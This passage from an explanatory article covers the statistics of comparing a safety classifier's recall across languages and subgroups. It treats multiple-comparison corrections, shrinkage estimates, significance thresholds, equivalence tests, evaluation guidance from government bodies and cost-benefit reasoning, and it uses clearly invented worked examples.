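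In very small subgroups, correcting for multiple comparisons can make significance impossible. If two subgroups have five positives each, the smallest p value Fisher's test can give is 0.008, when the classifier catches all five in one and none in the other. That is still too high to be significant after correcting for ten comparisons. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) call the range of group sizes where no result could reveal a disparity the "no-power" zone, and they recommend calculating its limits for each audit.

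Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated, as they are when several classifiers run on the same requests. Ten nearly identical tests carry little more risk of a false alarm than one. For such data with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which resamples the data to measure how the tests vary together.

In a safety test, missing a real gap can be worse than raising a false alarm. A developer could therefore use a lenient rule to choose one language for further testing and then collect new positives for it. The new test would need no correction for the original search, as long as it used only the new positives.

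### An audit of 158 patient groups

Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two models that predict which intensive-care patients will die in hospital, across 158 groups specified in advance and test data from 50,650 patients. Adu Bonsu could calculate a required sample size for 156 of the groups, and only 57 of those (36.5%) met it.

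| Groups defined by | Adequately powered |
| --- | --- |
| One feature, such as age | 75.0% |
| Two features | 31.3% |
| Three features | 0% |

Power here is the probability of detecting a difference in AUROC between the two models within a group, not a difference in recall between groups. Both comparisons run short of data as the groups get smaller.

In nine groups, the difference between the models was distinguishable from a preset minimum. Only one of these comparisons, among the 3,386 patients with a cardiac diagnosis, had adequate power. The much smaller group of 581 cardiac patients aged 80 or over scored highest on the audit's vulnerability index, which combines model disagreement with death rates. No group met the full criteria for high priority, with or without a Romano–Wolf correction.

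The order of the groups was also unstable. The index in the test data had almost no correlation (0.032) with the size of the model differences in separate validation data. This may be partly because the two rankings measure slightly different things, but Adu Bonsu treats the mismatch as a sign that the ranking depends on how the data were split.

A further analysis took the largest difference between any two of five models in each group, and the number of groups above the minimum rose from nine to 67. Adu Bonsu concludes that the result depends on which models one compares. However, some increase would occur by chance because the analysis kept the largest of ten pairwise differences.

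### Significant in one subgroup but not in another

Suppose the developer in the original two-language example had a recall target of 90%. The Wilson interval for Spanish has an upper limit of 88.0%, just below the target, while the interval for English includes the target. Spanish recall is therefore significantly below the target and English recall is not. These two results don't establish that the classifier works worse in Spanish, because the direct comparison between the languages had a p value of 0.16 and true English recall might be below the target too.

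*The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) describes this error. *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* (Gelman, 2005) gives a simple example. One experiment finds an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly significant. Another finds an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which isn't. The difference between the two effects is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, so it isn't significant.

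Even very different p values may not indicate a real difference between two effects. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p values of 0.2 and 0.005, which correspond to effects of 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors. If they came from two identical experiments, the effects would differ by 1.53 times the standard error of a single result, which is only 1.08 times the standard error of the difference.

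Often only one of two subgroups shows a significant result even when the treatment works equally well in both, so it is easy to conclude wrongly that the subgroups differ. According to *p value variability and subgroup testing*, if the treatment works equally well in both subgroups and the test has 50% power in each, there is a 50% chance that exactly one result will be significant.

The right approach is to test the difference itself. For recall in two languages, that means Fisher's test or an interval for the gap. The same principle applies if a new version of the classifier improves recall significantly in English but not in Spanish. With improvements d₁ and d₂ measured on separate positives, the developer should calculate

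z = (d₁ − d₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

and look for a value above 1.96 or below −1.96. Medical researchers call this a test for interaction. It usually has low power, so they sometimes raise the cut-off from 5% to 10%, which *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* accepts if they agree on it in advance.

A shortfall from a target can still matter on its own. The developer could fairly report that Spanish recall is below 90%, but would need the direct test to say that it is below English recall.

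### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Half took aspirin daily for a month and half took a placebo. Vascular causes killed 804 people in the aspirin group and 1,016 in the placebo group, a reduction of 23% with a p value below 0.000001.

In *Current misconception 3*, Peto (2011) explains how the researchers then made aspirin appear useless for some patients. They divided everyone by the 12 astrological birth signs, picked out the signs with the least promising results, and combined them.

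| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |

Aspirin seemed to do nothing for people born under Libra or Gemini but to halve deaths among Capricorns. Part of this is the error Gelman and Stern describe, since the result was significant for ten signs together and not for the other two. But a direct test would not have caught the problem, because these death counts would give a p value of about 0.02 for the difference between the two rows if the aspirin and placebo groups were equally large within each sign. That p value doesn't account for the researchers having chosen this pair of signs, out of 66 possible pairs, because it looked bad.

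One partial remedy is to specify a single subgroup comparison in advance and predict its direction. Peto warns that specifying several in advance can still produce seriously wrong answers. Another partial remedy is to rely mainly on the overall result, using aspirin's effect on everyone as the best estimate of its effect on people born under Gemini.

Unlike with star signs, there are good reasons to expect a classifier's recall to vary between languages, such as how much training data it had in each, so the overall figure may be wrong for some of them. Peto also notes that subgroup analyses are insensitive and can miss real and important differences.

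Software can now search for subgroups automatically, which makes it much easier to choose subgroups after seeing the results. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used clustering to divide chest X-rays into 15 groups. A classifier's recall for an enlarged heart ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded features such as sex, race and camera angle.

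The test set had 22,281 images, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a range that wide. But the clustering used the classifier's own predictions. The defining feature of the group with 98% recall was that the classifier tended to predict disease, and it wrongly flagged 98% of the healthy images in that group too. Any method that groups flagged images together will find high recall in that group and low recall elsewhere. Testing the groups on new images would rule out chance but not this circularity.

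### Pulling small subgroups towards the average

Shrinkage is a compromise between trusting each subgroup's own figure and using the overall figure for all of them. It moves each subgroup's estimate towards a shared average, and moves it further when the subgroup has less data. Statistical models that do this are often called hierarchical, and sharing information across subgroups in this way is called partial pooling.

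Suppose a classifier catches 24, 23, 23, 22, 22, 21, 21, 20, 19 and 15 positives in ten languages, out of 25 in each (invented data). Overall recall is 210 out of 250, or 84%.

1. The variance of the ten recall figures is 0.0107. Sampling alone would produce about 0.84 × 0.16/25, or 0.0054. Subtracting, as Lum and colleagues recommend, leaves an estimated true variance of 0.0053.
2. The weight on a language's own recall is the true variance divided by the sum of the true and sampling variances, or 0.0053/0.0107, which is about 0.5.
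3. The new estimate is 0.5 × the language's own recall + 0.5 × 84%.

The worst language rises from 60% to 72% and the best falls from 96% to 90%, so the gap between them shrinks from 36 points to 18.

The weight can also be written as n/(n + λ), where n is the number of positives in the subgroup and λ is about 25 here. The method therefore has the same effect as adding about 25 imaginary positives with 84% recall to each language. *MESD* (2026) uses the same form of weight in a fairness measure for explanations of models' decisions.

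| Invented data | Own recall | Weight on own recall | Shrunken estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 caught | 60% | 16% | 80% |
| 15 of 25 caught | 60% | 50% | 72% |
| 60 of 100 caught | 60% | 80% | 65% |

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, introduced a version for language models that pulls each topic's accuracy towards a regression model's prediction instead of a simple average. They drew small samples from large benchmarks 1,000 times and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data. The average squared error was 30% lower than with each topic's sample accuracy alone, about the improvement expected from 40% more questions. The 95% intervals were 20% narrower, though some contained the true value only slightly more than 90% of the time.

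Later work on AI evaluation applies the same idea to other problems. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses partial pooling to decide when an evaluation has enough data to end. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) pooled results across laboratory tasks and estimated that novices with access to a language model were 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence as those without it. The 95% interval ran from 0.69 to 2.35, so even with pooling, the results were consistent with access making novices less likely to complete the sequence or more than twice as likely.

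The main objection to shrinkage is that it can hide a truly bad subgroup. If the classifier caught only one of five positives in some language, the method above would estimate recall for that language at 73%. Languages with little data get estimates close to the average almost regardless of their results, and they may be the ones the classifier handles worst.

Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that their method minimises the average error across all subgroups, so it is the wrong choice for someone who cares about only a few of them. They also acknowledge that their intervals guarantee coverage only on average. With 20 subgroups, average coverage of 95% could mean that the intervals always contain the true recall for 19 subgroups and never contain it for the one with unusually low recall. More generally, a model that borrows information can give very precise but biased estimates when its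 assumptions fail. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) makes this criticism of an earlier auditing method.

Methods that ignore uncertain gaps can also hide a subgroup with poor recall. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes scoring each disparity by the distance from zero to the nearest end of its confidence interval, or as zero if the interval includes zero. The original 15-point gap between English and Spanish would score zero because its interval includes zero, even though the interval also extends to 36 points.

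A developer who uses shrinkage should therefore publish each subgroup's raw counts and ordinary interval beside the shrunken estimate. For the language with 15 catches out of 25, the Wilson interval is 41% to 77%, so true recall could be far below the shrunken estimate of 72%.

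## When is a difference in recall suggestive, and when is it definitive?

A difference in recall is suggestive if the data favour a real difference but a trivial one, or none, remains plausible. It is definitive if the data rule out both and the result holds up after checks on design, ties and repetition. Statisticians disagree about where to draw these lines, and some prefer not to draw them.

### The 5% rule and a stricter cut-off

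The original gap between English and Spanish, with a p value of 0.16, isn't significant by the usual 5% rule. But that rule doesn't measure whether a gap is large enough to matter. If a classifier caught 9,000 of 10,000 unsafe English requests and 8,900 of 10,000 Spanish ones (invented data), the p value would be about 0.02, but few developers would change anything because of a one-point gap.

Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors have proposed a stricter rule for new findings, under which only results with a p value at or below 0.005 would count as significant and those between 0.005 and 0.05 would be called suggestive. Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) describe and dispute this proposal in *Justify your alpha*.

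One argument for the change uses the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. For p values below about 0.37, a common upper limit is

Bayes factor ≤ −1/(e × p × ln p),

where e is about 2.718. The limit is 2.5 for a p value of 0.05 and 14 for a p value of 0.005. For the original gap it is only 1.3.

The odds of a real difference after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor. If one real difference exists for every ten comparisons without one, a p value of 0.05 raises the odds from 1 to 10 to at most 2.5 to 10, so a real difference is still less likely than no difference.

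The other argument concerns false positives. Suppose developers make 1,100 comparisons, and 100 of them involve a true gap. With a cut-off of 0.05, about 50 of the other 1,000 will be significant by chance. Even if the tests detect all 100 true gaps, a third of the significant results will be false. With a cut-off of 0.005, about 5% will be false.

That improvement depends on high power. With 30 and 24 positives and true gaps of 15 points, power is about 30% at the 5% cut-off and 9% at the stricter one. The developers would then find 30 true gaps and 50 false ones at the 5% cut-off. At the stricter cut-off they would find nine true gaps and five false ones, so more than a third of their findings would still be false.

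The classifier caught 27 of the 30 English requests. Under the proposal, the gap in recall would be suggestive if it caught 14 to 16 of the 24 Spanish requests, and significant if it caught 13 or fewer. It caught 18, so the gap doesn't meet either threshold.

### Justified cut-offs, or none

Lakens and colleagues agree that a p value near 0.05 is weak evidence, but see no reason to replace one arbitrary cut-off with another. They argue that nobody has representative data on how often researchers test true hypotheses, so the odds of 1 to 10 are poorly supported. Those odds look especially doubtful when comparing recall between languages, because a classifier trained mostly on English will probably work at least slightly worse in other languages.

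Supporters of the stricter cut-off also cite a large project that repeated psychology experiments. Of the original findings with p values below 0.005, 23 of 47 (49%) were replicated, compared with 11 of 45 (24%) of those between 0.005 and 0.05. Lakens and colleagues note that this comparison has a p value of 0.015, so the evidence is only suggestive by the proposal's own standard. Newcombe's interval for the 24-point gap runs from 5 to 42 points. Some of the gap may also come from researchers adjusting their analyses until the p value fell just below 0.05.

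They propose instead that researchers choose and justify a cut-off before collecting data, ideally by weighing the consequences of each kind of error. A developer screening languages for further testing might reasonably choose 20%, though not after seeing the p value. With 30 and 24 positives, this would raise the power to detect a 15-point gap from about 30% to 57%, and the original p value of 0.16 would have led to a follow-up test. However, up to one in five languages with no gap would get a needless follow-up.

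McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, would drop the cut-offs altogether and treat the p value as one piece of evidence among several, alongside earlier findings, the plausibility of an explanation, the quality of the data, and real-world costs and benefits. One of their main reasons is that an effect of exactly zero is rarely plausible. A classifier is unlikely to have exactly the same recall in two languages, so rejecting that possibility tells the developer little.

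Fixed cut-offs are useful because without one, a developer could describe any gap in whichever way was convenient. McShane and colleagues reply that p values aren't fully objective either, since they depend on the choice of test and on how researchers handle the data. The original gap, for example, has a p value of 0.16 by one version of Fisher's test and 0.27 by another. But McShane and colleagues deliberately provide no template for weighing the evidence, and their approach offers no protection against a developer who weighs it dishonestly.

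### The probability that English recall is higher

The 92% probability that true recall is higher in English, calculated with uniform priors, is nearly the same evidence as the p value of 0.16, though it seems much stronger. In simple comparisons like this one, the probability is usually close to one minus half the two-sided p value, which here is also 92%. Requiring a probability of 95% would therefore be about as strict as requiring a p value of 0.10.

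The 92% also leaves out the possibility of equal recall, because two independent uniform priors give exact equality zero probability. We can include it by calculating a Bayes factor from the same priors. If the recalls are separate, all 775 possible results are equally likely, so the observed one has a probability of 1/775, or 0.00129. If the languages share a single unknown recall, the probability is 0.00187. The data are therefore 1.4 times as probable under equal recall as under separate recalls.

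So the same data and priors can support both "English recall is probably higher" and "equal recall fits slightly better". The uniform priors allow for very large gaps, such as 60 or 80 points, which fit the data poorly. Priors concentrated on small gaps would give a different Bayes factor. This sensitivity is one reason Lakens and colleagues oppose using Bayes factors to set a cut-off for p values.

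The probability that the gap is large enough to matter is more useful. We can calculate it by applying the uniform-prior distribution that Bowyer and colleagues give for a single score to both recall scores. There is about an 82% chance that English recall is more than 5 points higher, a 15% chance that the two are within 5 points of each other, and a 3% chance that Spanish recall is more than 5 points higher. A prior that linked the languages would lower the 82%.

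### Comparing the interval with the smallest difference that matters

The smallest difference that matters is the recall gap below which no decision would change. The developer must set this threshold before seeing the data, because otherwise a developer who dislikes a result can raise the threshold until the gap looks trivial. If the threshold is 5 points, the 95% interval for the gap leads to one of four outcomes.

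- **Definitive difference:** the whole interval is beyond 5 points in one direction.
- **Definitive near-equality:** the whole interval is between −5 and +5 points.
- **Suggestive:** the observed gap is larger than 5 points, and the interval rules out a 5-point gap in the opposite direction but still includes gaps smaller than 5 points.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

| Invented data (English, Spanish) | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Fisher's p value | Probability that English is higher | Outcome |
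| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27/30, 18/24 | −5.3 to 35.9 | 0.16 | 92% | Inconclusive |
| 54/60, 36/48 | 0.7 to 29.8 | 0.067 | 98% | Suggestive |
| 270/300, 225/300 | 9.0 to 21.0 | below 0.0001 | above 99.9% | Definitive difference |
| 270/300, 270/300 | −4.9 to 4.9 | 1 | 50% | Definitive near-equality |

The first three rows have the same recalls and the same 15-point gap, and only the number of positives changes. With 300 positives in each language, 13 Spanish misses would have to become catches before the lower limit fell below 5 points. (Both "definitive" outcomes also depend on checks of the design, which an interval can't provide.)

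The original result misses the suggestive category by only 0.3 points, and would be in it if the developer had chosen a limit of 6 points. McShane and colleagues warn that cut-offs for intervals have much the same weakness as cut-offs for p values. A lower limit of −5.3 is not very different from one of −4.9, so a report should always give the interval along with the label.

Reaching a definitive result takes more positives than detecting a difference. If the true recalls are 90% and 75%, 100 positives in each language give an 80% chance of a significant gap. For an 80% chance that the whole interval for the gap is above 5 points, the developer would need about 220 in each.

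### Showing that two recalls are nearly equal

Researchers often take a nonsignificant difference as proof of no difference, an error that McShane and colleagues say even statisticians make. The data from the original test, for example, are compatible with a true gap of 36 points. An equivalence test instead puts the burden of proof on the claim of equality.

The standard version is TOST (two one-sided tests). One test must rule out a gap of 5 points or more in favour of English, and the other must rule out the same gap in favour of Spanish. Each test has a 5% cut-off, which is why TOST uses a 90% interval. The 95% interval in the table above is slightly stricter.

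The original test could never have passed. Even if the classifier had caught 25 of the 30 English requests and 20 of the 24 Spanish ones, a recall of 83.3% in both languages, the 90% interval for the difference would have run from about −16 to 18 points. If true recall were 90% in both languages, an 80% chance of passing would require about 620 positives in each, or about 155 with a 10-point limit.

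In their study of cancer patients' queries, Řeháček and colleagues claim only what an equivalence test supports. They measured how closely their detector's urgency grades matched those of oncologists on 90 real queries, using a weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For medical urgency, the detector scored 0.65, and two language models that a hospital could run itself scored 0.64 and 0.72. Neither model's score differed significantly from the detector's.

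An equivalence test showed only that the systems were within 0.18 of each other. That margin is wider than the 0.13 gap between the detector's score and the two oncologists' agreement with each other, which was 0.78. Řeháček and colleagues therefore claim "competitiveness, not equivalence" and say that a tighter margin would need a larger evaluation. They also chose the detector's configuration by its score on these same queries, which probably inflates its score.

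### Official guidance on uncertainty

Government bodies now recommend reporting uncertainty but don't say when a difference is definitive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the agency's January 2026 draft guide, which has a section on analysing and reporting results.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) separates performance on a fixed set of test questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the invented classifier always gives a request the same score, its recall gap on these 54 requests is 15 points, with no uncertainty. The interval of −5 to 36 points applies to unsafe requests in general. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population, and it asks evaluators to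 state which they are estimating and what they assume.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that includes the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), published its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian intervals with their results. It also recommends using power analysis to choose the number of test items, and calls it best practice to write down the research plan before collecting data. It explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results and adversarial tests of safeguards.

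AISI has developed HiBayES, a set of hierarchical Bayesian methods for small samples and results grouped by task or topic. However, *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a research review, concludes that evaluators have adopted such methods unevenly and that the field has no unified statistical framework.

### How to read a reported gap

Even a small p value doesn't make a difference in recall definitive. In the study by Řeháček and colleagues, the new detector caught every real emergency, including the eight that an existing guard model missed, so McNemar's exact test gives a p value of 0.008.

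But the detector also raised an alarm on 19.5% of 133 harmless queries, while the guard model raised none. The detector's higher recall may come partly from raising alarms more often in general. A language model also labeled these emergencies, and the team leaves validation on new queries to future work.

A reader can look for problems like these in a fixed order. The steps below use the original English and Spanish results, with some further invented details.

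1. **Find the counts.** The classifier caught 27 of 30 positives in English and 18 of 24 in Spanish. If a report gives only the percentages, the reader can't judge the gap.
2. **Check that the positives are independent.** The 54 requests came from 54 different people, and the developer ran each one once. If the 24 Spanish requests had been six requests reworded four times each, they could have carried little more information than six positives.
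3. **Look for ties at the threshold.** Eight Spanish positives scored exactly 7. Raising the threshold to 8 would widen the gap from 15 to 42 points, so its size depends heavily on the threshold, although English is ahead at both.
4. **Find out what the developer decided in advance.** A plan dated before the test names the threshold of 7, the comparison of English with Spanish, and the 5-point limit. If the developer had chosen Spanish as the worst of ten languages, the p value and interval would overstate the evidence.
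5. **Compare the interval with the smallest difference that matters.** The interval runs from −5.3 to 35.9 points, so the result is inconclusive, just short of suggestive.
6. **See how few cases would change the verdict.** One more Spanish miss would raise the lower limit to −2 points and make the result suggestive. Any disputed label therefore deserves attention.
7. **Look for a repeat on new positives.** The developer collects 100 new unsafe requests in each language, and the classifier catches 91 in English and 78 in Spanish. The new gap is 13 points, with an interval of 2.9 to 23.0.

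The second test makes it much more likely that recall really is lower in Spanish. It still isn't definitive, because the gap could be as small as 3 points, which the developer decided in advance was too small to matter.

The order of the steps is useful because an early failure can make the later ones pointless. There is little point in calculating a precise interval if the positives are copies of one another or if their number is unreported.

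### Acting before the evidence is definitive

For a developer, deciding what to believe about a gap is separate from deciding what to do about it. McShane and colleagues consider cost-benefit calculations clearly better than fixed statistical cut-offs for regulatory, policy and business decisions. If a missed request could do serious harm and extra checks take little effort, waiting for a definitive result can be worse than adding the checks now.

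Suppose that collecting new positives will take three months, during which people will send 200 unsafe Spanish requests. Each one the classifier misses causes $5,000 of harm on average. For $50,000, the developer could have people review borderline Spanish requests during those months, which would raise Spanish recall to the English level. (All these figures are invented.) The review is worth its cost if

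200 × gap × $5,000 > $50,000,

which means a gap of more than 5 points. A calculation like this is also a good way to choose the smallest difference that matters in the first place.

| Best estimate of the true gap | Extra misses without the review | Harm prevented | Net benefit of the review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 points, as observed | 30 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| 7.5 points, shrunk by half | 15 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
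| 3 points, shrunk heavily | 6 | $30,000 | −$20,000 |

The decision depends on the best estimate of the gap and on the costs, not on the p value. Even a developer who believes that chance produced half of the observed gap should pay for the review. If each miss caused $50,000 of harm, a gap of half a point would justify it. If each caused $500, the gap would have to exceed 50 points, which the interval rules out. The developer should then collect more positives instead.

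But acting on noise also costs money, and the cost grows with the number of languages a developer tests. In the earlier example of ten languages, all with a true recall of 85% and 25 positives, each language had a 7% chance of scoring 72% or lower. A developer who paid for a review whenever that happened would spend an average of $35,000 per evaluation on languages with no real problem.

Extra review of Spanish requests would also burden users. It would delay harmless requests and let strangers read more of Spanish speakers' private messages, possibly because of a few unlucky results. It could take reviewers away from a language with a worse problem that the test happened to miss.

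The calculation should include these costs. They are a good reason to use a shrunken estimate of the gap when Spanish stood out among many languages, and to prefer measures that are easy to reverse. For example, the developer could approve the review for three months and renew it only if the new positives still show a gap large enough to justify the cost.
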